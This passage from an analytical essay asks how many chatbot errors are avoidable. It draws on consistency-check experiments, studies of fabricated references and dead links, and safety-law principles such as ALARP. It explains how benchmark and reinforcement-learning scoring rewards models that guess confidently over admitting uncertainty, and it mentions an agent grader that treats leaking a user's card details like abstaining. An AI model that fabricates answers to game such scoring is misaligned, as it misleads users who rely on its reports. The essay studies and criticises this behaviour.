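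Even with perfect grading, these rates would not be the rates that users experience. AA-Omniscience gives all 3,000 questions the same weight, however rarely people ask them, and its leading results come from settings such as "max" effort, which many users won't choose. A chatbot with a 22% error rate on this test could have a much lower rate among people who mostly ask about well-known subjects, or a higher one among people who ask about obscure subjects. Measuring the rate users experience would require checking the answers in a random sample of real conversations.

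## How much of the measured error could be avoided

No published theorem gives a lower bound on a deployed assistant's error rate, because the numerical bounds are for calibrated base models. So nobody can calculate how much of an assistant's error is avoidable by subtracting a known lower bound from its observed rate, and any estimate has to be indirect.

Avoidable error can be estimated indirectly, because the floor can't be higher than an error rate that some system has already reached. If one system gives wrong answers to 44% of a test's questions and another of the same kind gives wrong answers to 14%, the floor for that kind of system is at most 14%. At least 30 percentage points of the first system's error are therefore avoidable, and possibly more. The comparison is only fair if both systems have the same task. For instance, a low error rate reached by abstaining puts no limit on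 the floor for a system that has to answer every question.

### Asking the same model twice

Kalai and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently. The model then received each question with its two responses and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first response; otherwise it returned "I don't know".

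A model that is guessing a date will often give a different one when asked again, as DeepSeek did with Kalai's birthday. A model that has learned the date will usually repeat it, so disagreement between the answers is a sign of guessing.

The paper reports the share of right answers and also that share minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rate is the difference between the two scores. GPT-5 scored 49% and 5% without the check, which means 44% of its responses were wrong. With the check it scored 42% and 28%, so 14% were wrong. The same subtraction for all four models gives:

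| Model | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% | 0.30 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude. Without the check, Claude abstained on about a third of the questions, compared with 1% to 7% for the others, so it may have had fewer guesses for the check to remove.

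The last column also gives the penalty per error above which the check improves a model's score. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses L points, the check changes GPT-5's score on 100 questions by 30 × L − 7. This is positive when L is more than 7/30, or about 0.23. For Gemini 3 Pro, L has to be more than 0.53. (Rounding in the published scores could move these values by up to 0.1.) Leaving aside its running costs, the check is therefore worth having for anyone who thinks an error does at least a little over half as much harm as a right answer does good. For three of the models, it is worth having even if errors do less harm than that.

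GPT-5 had the same knowledge with and without the check, so at least 30 of its 44 percentage points of error came from answering when it could have abstained. No theorem about missing facts makes those errors unavoidable.

The remaining 14% could also be reduced. The check misses an error whenever a model gives the same wrong answer twice, and Kalai and colleagues chose this method for its simplicity, noting that some others are more effective. Part of the remainder may also come from faulty questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or because websites disagree about the answer. A model that answers such a question correctly will tend to give the same answer twice, so it will pass the check and still be marked wrong. Faulty questions could account for up to 3 of the 9 points that Gemini 3 Pro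 had left.

Some errors disappeared with even less effort. Kalai and colleagues tested single answers again, this time adding an instruction to each question that explained the scoring, including half credit for abstaining. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose from 43% to 46% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 5% to 18% for GPT-5, from 2% to 22% for Grok 4 and from 7% to 14% for Claude Opus 4.5. For Grok 4 and Claude, the instruction helped about as much as the second answer did.

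Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages don't describe the assistants people use now. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on current models to find out how many of their errors a second answer would remove.

### Two models that know about as much as each other

The difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA gives a second estimate of the avoidable error. The *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model family, lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues, who call the newer model GPT-5-mini, tested both models again for the *Nature* article, once with only the question and once with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

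| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the bare question, GPT-5-mini made 56 fewer errors than o4-mini per 100 questions and gave 4.6 fewer right answers. That is about 12 errors avoided for each right answer lost, a much better ratio than the two-answer check achieved. The figures from OpenAI's test, which Kalai and colleagues also use, are even more favourable, with 49 errors avoided for two right answers lost. GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of the questions in one test and 63% in the other, so the exact size of the difference between the models evidently depends on the settings.

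GPT-5-mini's low error rate in the first test was not a result of knowing more than o4-mini. When it was told to guess, GPT-5-mini got about as many answers right as o4-mini and about as many wrong. This result addresses much of the concern that the two models can't be fairly compared because they were trained differently and might know different things.

In the two rows for GPT-5-mini, the instruction added about 62 answers per 100 questions but only about 6 right answers. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

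Most of o4-mini's errors could have been avoided, since a model with about the same knowledge made roughly a quarter as many. o4-mini was probably an older model that OpenAI hadn't yet trained to abstain as the other model did. The theorems don't explain that difference in training, which reflects what one company had managed to do by a certain date.

Even if an assistant had to answer every question, a 77% error rate would be far above the lowest that language models can achieve. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 99% of the same questions and got 28% wrong. Its lower error rate came from having more factual knowledge, which may require a larger and more expensive model.

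### References to works that don't exist

The previous two estimates rely on abstention, and the theorems allow for some of the facts in SimpleQA being missing from the training text. Invented references are a clearer case of avoidable error, because most publications are mentioned several times, so the statistical floor should be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest in *Nature* that these errors come from the models themselves, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would.

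Another reason to expect a low floor is that a request for references on climate models has hundreds of acceptable answers. The model can choose works it has learned well, or stop after four if it can't think of a fifth, so it never has to supply the details of a work it doesn't know. By contrast, a question about Zoe's birthday has one right answer, and a model that never saw it can only guess or abstain.

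The observed rates are still high. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked nearly 70,000 of them against three scholarly databases. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten were the cheaper models in their families, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

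These rates are somewhat too high, because a real work can be missing from the databases or fail to match its entry. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references he had classed as invented, and 8 turned out to be real. Reducing all the rates by the same proportion would leave a range of about 10% to 51%.

In Naser's counts, GPT-5-mini gave 3,149 references that he could verify and 406 that he couldn't. With the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 2,949 that he could verify and 3,885 that he couldn't. GPT-5-mini made about a tenth as many errors and supplied slightly more real references. Here the lower error rate didn't reduce the number of correct answers, unlike in the SimpleQA experiments. Newer models aren't always better, though. Haiku 4.5 had a higher error rate than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, whose rate was 48.8%.

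All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, with an overall difference of 19 percentage points. Recent works have had less time to collect mentions, so their singleton rate may be higher, and this may well explain part of the difference. That would justify some caution about claiming that the minimum error rate is zero for every kind of reference, but it would hardly justify a rate above 50%, because the model can choose which works to name.

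Newer models still fabricate many references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. Among five models released in 2026, 35.3% of the responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every field. A response counted as fabricated if neither four bibliographic indexes nor a manual review could confirm it. When the cited work did exist, models usually got the journal, year and first author right but tended to invent the other authors. The prompts asked for complete bibliographic details, which may have encouraged the models to fill in fields they would otherwise have left out.

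Web search should make this kind of error even easier to avoid, because it gives the assistant the addresses of real pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web links in answers from ten models and agents with search. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These links had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 13.3%, in its "deep research" mode, which carries out many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, and Rao and colleagues speculate that it may cite only pages it has visited.

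They then gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. The tool is 83 lines of code. The share of broken links, including links to real pages that had since gone offline, fell as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites block automated visitors, and in a separate count in the paper, GPT-5.1's remaining share of probably invented links was 1.8%. A working link may also lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. But if 83 lines of code can remove most of the invented links, those links were avoidable.

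Invented references reach print because authors, reviewers and journals often don't check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and gave what he calls a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. A separate audit, published in *The Lancet*, found about 4 invented references per 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the auditors suspect language models but don't rule out other causes, such as companies that sell fake papers. Neither figure is a model's error rate, because both are measured over published work, from which people have already removed an unknown number of invented references.

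### Looking for a floor in real training data

To estimate the gap directly, someone would have to choose a type of fact, count how many examples appear exactly once in the model's actual training text, measure the model's miscalibration, and compare the resulting floor with the model's errors on the same type of fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* comes closest among recent papers to applying the theory at a realistic scale, but it doesn't make this comparison.

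Its experiments start with two openly released models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. The researchers trained them further on 10,000 examples of materials or 20,000 of DNA sequences, then on a smaller set that included written reasoning. They chose the singleton rate of these sets, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They didn't measure the rate in the models' original training text, so the results don't establish a floor for either model's error rate.

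The definition of a singleton also differs from the one in the theorem. In the materials experiment, a singleton is a combination of chemical elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appears once in the training set, while the model's task is to name an exact formula. Several formulas can belong to one combination, so the singleton rate for combinations can't simply stand in for the rate at which formulas are missing.

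The trends agree with the theory when the test comes from the same source as the training data. As the singleton rate rose, gpt-oss-20b produced more formulas that it hadn't seen in training, both correct and false.

The agreement broke down on materials that entered the database later. Between 98% and 99% of the output was new whatever the singleton rate, and a higher singleton rate was accompanied by fewer false formulas rather than more. The paper attributes this to the change in the data, since the theorem only covers new examples from the source that produced the training text. This is a problem for computing a chatbot's error floor from its training corpus, because people's questions don't follow the same distribution as documents on the web. Even a perfect count of one-off facts would give a floor for a different task.

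The available evidence is therefore enough to set a minimum for particular gaps, such as 30 points for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, but not to give a figure for chatbots in general.

### Why avoidable errors persist

A second answer or one added instruction removes many errors, yet developers hadn't already removed them. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the way benchmarks score abstentions. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". A guess always has some chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

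Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models in their preprint. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B has the same knowledge but guesses whenever A would abstain. B gets every question right that A does, plus a few by luck, so it scores higher on benchmarks. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their benchmark scores will keep choosing models like B.

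This is roughly what happened with the real models. On the share of right answers, GPT-5-mini scored below o4-mini, although it made far fewer errors. The two-answer check lowered the same score by 3 to 13 points for the four larger models, so by that measure it would look like a step backwards. When the question itself stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score of every model, including when errors carried no penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

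Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives minimal credit for admitting ignorance. In WildBench, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can still score higher than an honest "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no credit for abstention in four other well-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model with no knowledge earns a quarter of a point on average by picking at random.

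The problem is worse when a benchmark is also used for training. For example, developers can use scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as rewards in reinforcement learning. A response without the right number scores zero, so training never rewards admitting uncertainty more than giving a wrong answer.

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions, also favor guessing. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes an agent that lacks information it needs. Stopping to ask uses up steps and may leave the task unfinished, while a guess might earn full credit. The paper cites other researchers' observation that current graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

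*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats some hallucination as guaranteed. It attributes a baseline of errors to fundamental limits and imperfect data, and additional errors to evaluations that reward guessing. It doesn't estimate how large either part is.

The explanation is persuasive about the incentive but less so about how much the incentive matters. No experiment here trained one model under ordinary scoring and an otherwise identical one under scoring that rewards abstention. Three of the four researchers behind the *Nature* article also disclose that they work or have worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that points to the whole field's benchmarks is convenient for a developer. Developers don't have to optimize for leaderboards. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini while most of these benchmarks were in use, and the model abstained on more than half of SimpleQA.

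Better scoring methods are available. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the product is more than 80% likely to be right. The products aren't given the rule, so the test measures how they behave for ordinary customers. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the rule in the question so that a model can adjust. They concede that users rarely specify such a rule, and a model that abstains well when given the rule may still guess without it.

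Scoring abstentions also raises technical problems. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests openly released models under stated rules, compares a score that uses a grader to identify abstentions with one that looks for a phrase of abstention in the reply's first sentence. For one version of the model OLMo 3, the choice of method accounted for 0.273 of a 0.309 difference between the scores. Benchmark designers need to settle how to identify abstentions before rewarding them, or developers may end up optimising the wording of the first sentence.

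### What it costs to avoid an error

The best defense of current error rates is that avoiding errors also means losing some right answers. Per 100 questions, the two-answer check removed 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 71 right answers and 13 of Grok 4's 49. Users will notice the loss of more than a quarter of the right answers. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, says in an IBM Think article that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either.

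The check also uses at least twice the computing power of a single answer, because each question needs two full answers and a comparison, and the user has to wait for the comparison. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment, which covered four models, five versions of the prompt and 4,326 questions. That is about three cents for each checked question, of which perhaps two cents paid for the check itself. If GPT-5's costs were typical, the check cost about seven cents for each error it avoided. For Claude Opus 4.5, which avoided a third as many errors, it would be about 20 cents.

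Seven cents is trivial to a lawyer checking a date for a court filing, but it could be a serious expense for a company that answers a huge number of casual questions for free. The company could reduce the cost by running the check only on factual questions or only for users who ask for it.

Checking references takes less work, but the checkers make mistakes. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking tools, notes that the organisers of the ICLR 2026 conference used an automated checker, rejected papers with references confirmed to be invented, and reported a significant rate of false alarms. Real references greatly outnumber invented ones in most papers, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than there are invented references. If 100 out of 10,000 references are invented and a checker wrongly flags 2% of the real ones, it raises 198 false alarms, about twice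 the number of invented references. A person has to look at each flagged reference before anyone acts on it.

A tool may also be of little use to a weak model, so errors that an expensive model can avoid may not be avoidable in the same way for a cheap one. In preliminary tests by Rao and colleagues, the small model GPT-5-nano called the link checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. About 7.5% of its final links were still dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

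Changes to pretraining, the main phase of training, are riskier. Santosh Vempala told IBM Think that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during this phase, but that this might have other undesirable consequences. Researchers don't fully understand why next-word prediction works so well, so they can't be sure what such a change would damage. The methods described above don't require it because they all apply to models that have finished training.

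Reducing errors could also mean losing some new ideas. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* points out that a model can't discover anything if it only repeats what it has seen. If each new candidate has a probability p of being true, the model makes on average p/(1 − p) discoveries for every falsehood. At 50% that is one discovery per falsehood, and at 20% it is one for every four. A chemist who can test candidates quickly may be happy with either rate. This is a reason to let a model propose hypotheses that may be false, as long as it labels them as hypotheses. It doesn't justify presenting an untested formula as an established one or inventing a coauthor.

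Avoiding errors can mean losing some right answers, waiting longer or spending more money, so some avoidable errors may not be worth removing. A developer who makes this argument has accepted that the errors aren't inevitable and has to defend them with figures for each of those losses. For GPT-5 in February 2026, avoiding 30 wrong answers meant losing seven right ones and spending perhaps two dollars.

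## What makes an error rate acceptable

A developer who decides that a second answer costs too much is making a choice and can give reasons for it. The argument from inevitability leaves out both the choice and the reasons. Its conclusion, "these errors are acceptable", follows from "no system can avoid all errors" only with the added premise, usually unstated, that nobody is to blame for what they couldn't have avoided.

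### What the premise about blame excuses

Most people accept something like this premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), someone who says "It was unavoidable" is naturally read as appealing to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. We don't blame a man for stealing a colleague's lunch if a bully forced him to. *Inability and obligation in moral judgment* also found in experiments that people's judgments of blame depended heavily on what the person being judged was able to do.

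Even with the premise added, the argument doesn't show that nobody is to blame for the present error rate. The premise excuses only the errors up to the floor, which the developer couldn't have avoided, and not the errors above it. In the earlier example, with a floor of 2% and an observed rate of 12%, it excuses one error in six. The floor for a deployed assistant is unknown, so its developer can't say how many errors the premise excuses.

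Whether an error was avoidable also depends on what we hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who hands his wallet to a mugger. He could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm, but not if we hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life more than his money. Likewise, nearly all of a chatbot's errors were unavoidable if we hold fixed its design, price and release date, but the developer chose all three. The statistical theorems hold much less fixed (mainly calibration and the contents of the training text), so developers can use them to excuse far fewer errors.

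Philosophers also dispute the principle itself. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked it with cases in which a person does wrong for his own reasons, unaware that he couldn't have done anything else. Similarly, many people would blame a developer for never trying to reduce its errors, even if it later learned that none of them could have been avoided.

### Choosing to take on the task

Even a system's irreducible errors can be avoided by not using it for the task. The Roman jurist Gaius rejected a similar excuse in the second century AD. A mule driver whose mules had trampled a slave to death pleaded that he was too inexperienced to hold them back. Gaius held him liable, and said the same of a driver who was too weak, because nobody should take on a task if he knows or ought to know that his weakness could endanger others. Klausberger (2022) explains in *Is Iniuria autem occidere intellegitur,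 cuius dolo aut culpa id acciderit* that the fault lies in taking on a dangerous activity beyond one's abilities, not in being weak.

By that moment the driver could do nothing about the mules, but he could have turned down the job. Similarly, a hospital that lets a chatbot set drug doses may be unable to prevent a particular wrong dose, but it didn't have to give the chatbot the task. Appealing to a theorem makes it harder to avoid blame under Gaius's condition about knowledge, because a developer who cites a proof that its model must make errors can hardly claim that it didn't know the model would make them.

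In another of Gaius's cases, a man borrows silver for a dinner party, takes it on a journey instead and loses it in a shipwreck. He couldn't have prevented the shipwreck, but he has to pay for the silver because he had no permission to take it travelling. By this reasoning, a company that buys a chatbot to draft advertisements and then has it answer questions about drug interactions takes on much of the responsibility for its errors. If the developer advertised the chatbot for medical questions, the developer shares that responsibility.

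In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, most participants judged that a man ought to keep a promise he was unable to keep, but only when the inability was his own fault.

A party may have to pay for damage even if it was not at fault. In Roman law, a resident was liable for harm from anything thrown from his upper floor, whoever threw it, and an innkeeper was liable for thefts by his staff. Klausberger's rationale for the second rule is that a business that gains from using assistants shouldn't pass the risks on to the public. A developer could accept liability on this basis without admitting that it did anything wrong.

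By Gaius's reasoning, using an unreliable tool is not always wrong. Klausberger describes the driver as liable for getting into the situation unnecessarily. A parent with a sick child and no doctor within reach may have good reason to ask a chatbot, even one that makes many mistakes. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else the parent could do, not on the lowest error rate a chatbot could achieve.

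### Too high at the floor, harmless far above it

The mushroom app from the earlier example would be too dangerous even at its floor. So would a hospital system that proposes a wrong dose in 0.5% of cases, if no system of its kind can do better and the hospital gives the doses without checking them. The gap between the system's error rate and its floor is zero, but a hospital that gives 1,000 doses a day would still give five wrong ones.

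Even when the error rate is far above the floor, the errors can be as harmless as the false etymologies behind the team names. Suppose a chatbot suggests 20 titles for an essay, and eight of them refer to something that isn't in it. The error rate is 40%, while the floor could be zero because the model has the whole essay to work from. The writer crosses out the eight bad titles in a few seconds and picks one of the others.

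How close an error rate is to the lowest possible rate therefore doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Safety regulators have long treated the two separately. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator for safety at work, decides which risks to permit. One of its criteria sets a maximum level of risk for any individual. If a risk is above that limit and nobody can reduce it, it is "unacceptable whatever the benefits", so being unable to reduce it is a reason to stop the activity.

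HSE's suggested limits are a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE derived these figures from the activities that are hardest to control, so feasibility did play some part. But an activity rarely gets a higher limit because its own risks are hard to reduce. Most British industries are far below the limit for workers. In construction, the risk in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

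An error rate that sounds low can still be too high for the job. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines using language models to search each day's news for a rare event, such as an emerging crisis, that has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any day. The best models on a well-known leaderboard hallucinated in just under 1% of their short summaries. If the search had a 1% chance each day of reporting an event that didn't happen, it would produce about ten false reports and one true one over 1,000 days. About ten in eleven reports would be false, even though the system was right on 99% of days.

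### One error rate, three different uses

To judge an error rate, we need to know how much harm an error does and how likely someone is to notice it in time. Furze (2026) makes these the axes of a chart in *Cost versus Catchability in AI Use*. Cook uses a similar chart in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, comparing the harm from an error with the effort of checking for one. Cook considers generating pictures an ideal use, since mistakes usually matter little and anyone can see whether a picture looks right. Generating code for a safety-critical system is a bad use if the person requesting it can't program. Cook believes that models will always hallucinate but doesn't infer that their errors are acceptable.

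We can turn this into a calculation, again with invented numbers. An assistant saves an employee $4 worth of time with every right answer, and 5% of its answers are wrong. Checking an answer costs $1 and catches 90% of the errors. An error that the employee catches does no harm, but it doesn't save any time either. If an uncaught error costs L dollars, the average value of an answer is

without a check: 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × L

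with a check: 0.95 × 4 − 0.005 × L − 1.

The second formula has 0.005 because one error in ten gets past the check. The results for three uses are:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Value per answer, unchecked | Value per answer, checked |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (ideas for a newsletter) | $3.70 | $2.79 |
| $60 (a wrong delivery date) | $0.80 | $2.50 |
| $5,000 (a wrong clause in a contract) | −$246.20 | −$22.20 |

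The error rate is 5% in every row. The employee should use the newsletter ideas without checking them, check the delivery dates, and not use the assistant for contracts at all. Checking is worthwhile when an uncaught error costs more than about $22. Above $560, the assistant does more harm than good even if the employee checks its work.

A 5% error rate does the same damage whether the lowest possible rate is 5% or zero. The lowest possible rate matters when the company decides what to do about the contracts. With the same check, the assistant would break even at an error rate of about 0.6%. If a theorem sets a floor of 2% for this kind of system, improving the assistant can't bring its error rate down to 0.6%. The company would need a check that catches more than 97% of errors, a different kind of system, or a lawyer.

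Averages like these leave out who bears the loss. If the employee saves the $4 and a customer loses the $5,000, a positive average does not help the customer. The calculation also counts no loss for a caught error, although the employee then has to do the work another way. *The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025) offers a formula for judging whether generative AI is worth its cost, which includes people's time and, in particular, the time they spend checking.

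### Benefits, and warnings to users

Current error rates have better defenses than inevitability. The most obvious is that a system's benefits exceed the harm from its errors. This can be true, as it is for the newsletter ideas. To show it for a real product, a defender needs the error rate in ordinary use, the harm a typical error does, and the value of the right answers. These differ so much between uses that an overall total for chatbots would be little help in deciding whether to use one for contracts.

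Doing more good than harm also leaves room for improvement. A car without seat belts may do more good than harm, since people need to get to work. That justifies driving it if there is no better car, but not leaving out the seat belts.

Another defense is that users were warned and can check the answers. In the example above, checking turns delivery dates from a marginal use into a good one because it catches 90% of the errors. If it caught only 20%, checking would lower the value of an answer from $0.80 to $0.40, because the employee would spend a dollar on each check and still miss most of the errors. Anyone making this defense therefore needs to know how often users check and what share of the errors they catch.

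There are reasons to doubt that the numbers would be good. A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes appears with true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help anyone find the false ones. Cook points out that AI errors are plausible by construction. For example, a model might name Chicago as the capital of Illinois, but not Seattle. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) argues that people who use language models to save time are less likely to compare several answers. Jones adds that people have learned to trust computers, and cites the Post Office Horizon case, in which belief in a computer system's output sent people to jail. Jones's argument is an opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the fact that checking uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

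The people who most need to check an AI's output may also be the least able to. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Riana Pfefferkorn's analysis of a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. People without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases in which a party had submitted a filing with such errors. Many of these errors therefore came from people with no legal training to help them recognize an invented case. The data doesn't show whether they make more errors per filing than lawyers do, because the database doesn't count filings without errors.

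### Comparison with people

People make mistakes too, so a system that makes fewer could be an improvement even if it makes many. In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler (2025) argues that critics condemn AI for faults they excuse in people. Some complain, for instance, that a model gives different answers to the same question. Miessler replies that 100 security experts would also disagree about how to do a security assessment, and that one expert's work would vary a great deal if they did the same assessment ten times.

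Some evidence suggests a double standard for human and machine errors. *Human error is ok, machine madness is a no no* (2026) describes psychological research on a "perfection scheme", the expectation that machines, unlike people, should perform without fault. A 2022 study found that people reacted more strongly when an AI violated this expectation. In other research, customers got angrier at self-service machines than at employees who failed in the same way, and empathy softened their anger only towards the employees.

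People's anger at errors is a poor measure of harm, so someone defending current error rates can reasonably ask critics to set it aside and count the errors that people and AI systems make. For the comparison to be fair, both must answer the same questions, be judged by the same definition of an error and be equally free to abstain. A doctor who says "I'd have to look that up" shouldn't score worse than a chatbot that guesses.

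The harm from errors depends partly on how many go uncaught, which even a fair count of errors doesn't measure. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people have spent millennia building safeguards against common human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limbs before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one. These safeguards may not work against errors of a different kind. Suppose clerks err in 4% of cases and their colleagues catch three-quarters of the errors, so 1% get through. A chatbot errs in only 3% of cases, but its errors are harder to spot and the same colleagues catch half. Then 1.5% get through, and replacing the clerks with the more accurate chatbot increases the harm by half.

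The acceptable error rate also depends on how many copies of a system are in use. *It's easier to forgive a human than a robot* describes a hypothetical company whose self-driving cars carry half of all Americans and are 50% safer than human drivers. Road accidents killed 42,795 people in the United States in 2022, so the company would be responsible for more than 10,000 deaths a year. The essay concludes that robots have to be "virtually perfect" to be accepted. This may be right as a prediction about public opinion, but it is hard to defend as a standard for acceptable risk, because about 10,000 more people would die each year without the cars. Still, there is a good reason to expect more of the company than of a single driver, because the company can correct a fault in every car with one update.

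The realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a reference book, a search engine or a better version of the same chatbot, as well as a person. GPT-5 with a second answer and a consistency check, for example, was a realistic alternative to GPT-5 without them, so a chatbot that makes fewer errors than a tired clerk can still make far more than it needs to.

### When fewer errors cost too much

The remaining defense is that reducing errors further would cost more than it saves. This defense directly addresses the gap between current and achievable error rates, and it will sometimes be correct. The check avoided 30 errors for GPT-5 on 100 SimpleQA questions, but it lost seven right answers and cost about two dollars. If a right answer is worth ten cents, the total cost was about $2.70, or nine cents per error avoided. A developer who can show that a typical error does less than nine cents' worth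 of harm has a reason not to run the check.

British safety law addresses arguments of this type by requiring employers to keep many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase got its meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

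HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates this with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be. HSE accepts that harm will still sometimes occur, because nobody can eliminate a risk entirely "unless the activity is stopped". The argument from inevitability starts from the same fact, but under HSE's rule employers are still expected to do what else they can to reduce the risk, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

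The rule is also stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If each error on SimpleQA did five cents' worth of harm, avoiding 30 of them would be worth $1.50. The check costs $2.70, or 1.8 times as much, so it would fail an ordinary comparison. Under the ALARP test, the developer would still have to run the check unless it could show that 1.8 is grossly disproportionate. HSE doesn't say what ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, but it believes the acceptable ratio rises with the risk, so the developer of a medical chatbot would have to do much more than the developer of a quiz game.

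This law covers health and safety at work, and nobody is required to apply it to wrong answers about history. But several of its details are useful for judging a developer's excuses. A particular company's ability to afford a precaution doesn't count, so a small developer couldn't use lack of money as an excuse. A practice that everyone in an industry follows may still fall short, and new technology can raise the standard. "All chatbots guess" would therefore be a weak defense once a cheap check was available.

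The "reasonably practicable" test also protects the developer. HSE warns its inspectors that a standard isn't reasonably practicable just because a few employers have adopted it. Gemini 4 Carbon's error rate of about 5% on AA-Omniscience shows that such a rate is possible, but not that every competitor could match it at a reasonable cost. The law also doesn't require every imaginable safeguard. Bill Callaghan, chair of the Health and Safety Commission, said at the launch of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated" but must be properly controlled (EHS Today, *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*).

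Even if every impossibility proof were wrong and a system with no errors could exist, that would not change whether the benefits of present systems exceed their harms. People would make as many mistakes as before, users would be just as able or unable to check the answers, and a second answer would still cost a few cents. An impossibility theorem could help only the argument about cost, by showing that no amount of money will reduce errors below a certain rate. To show that, it would have to give a number that applies to the product in question.

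### Does criticism of errors demand perfection?

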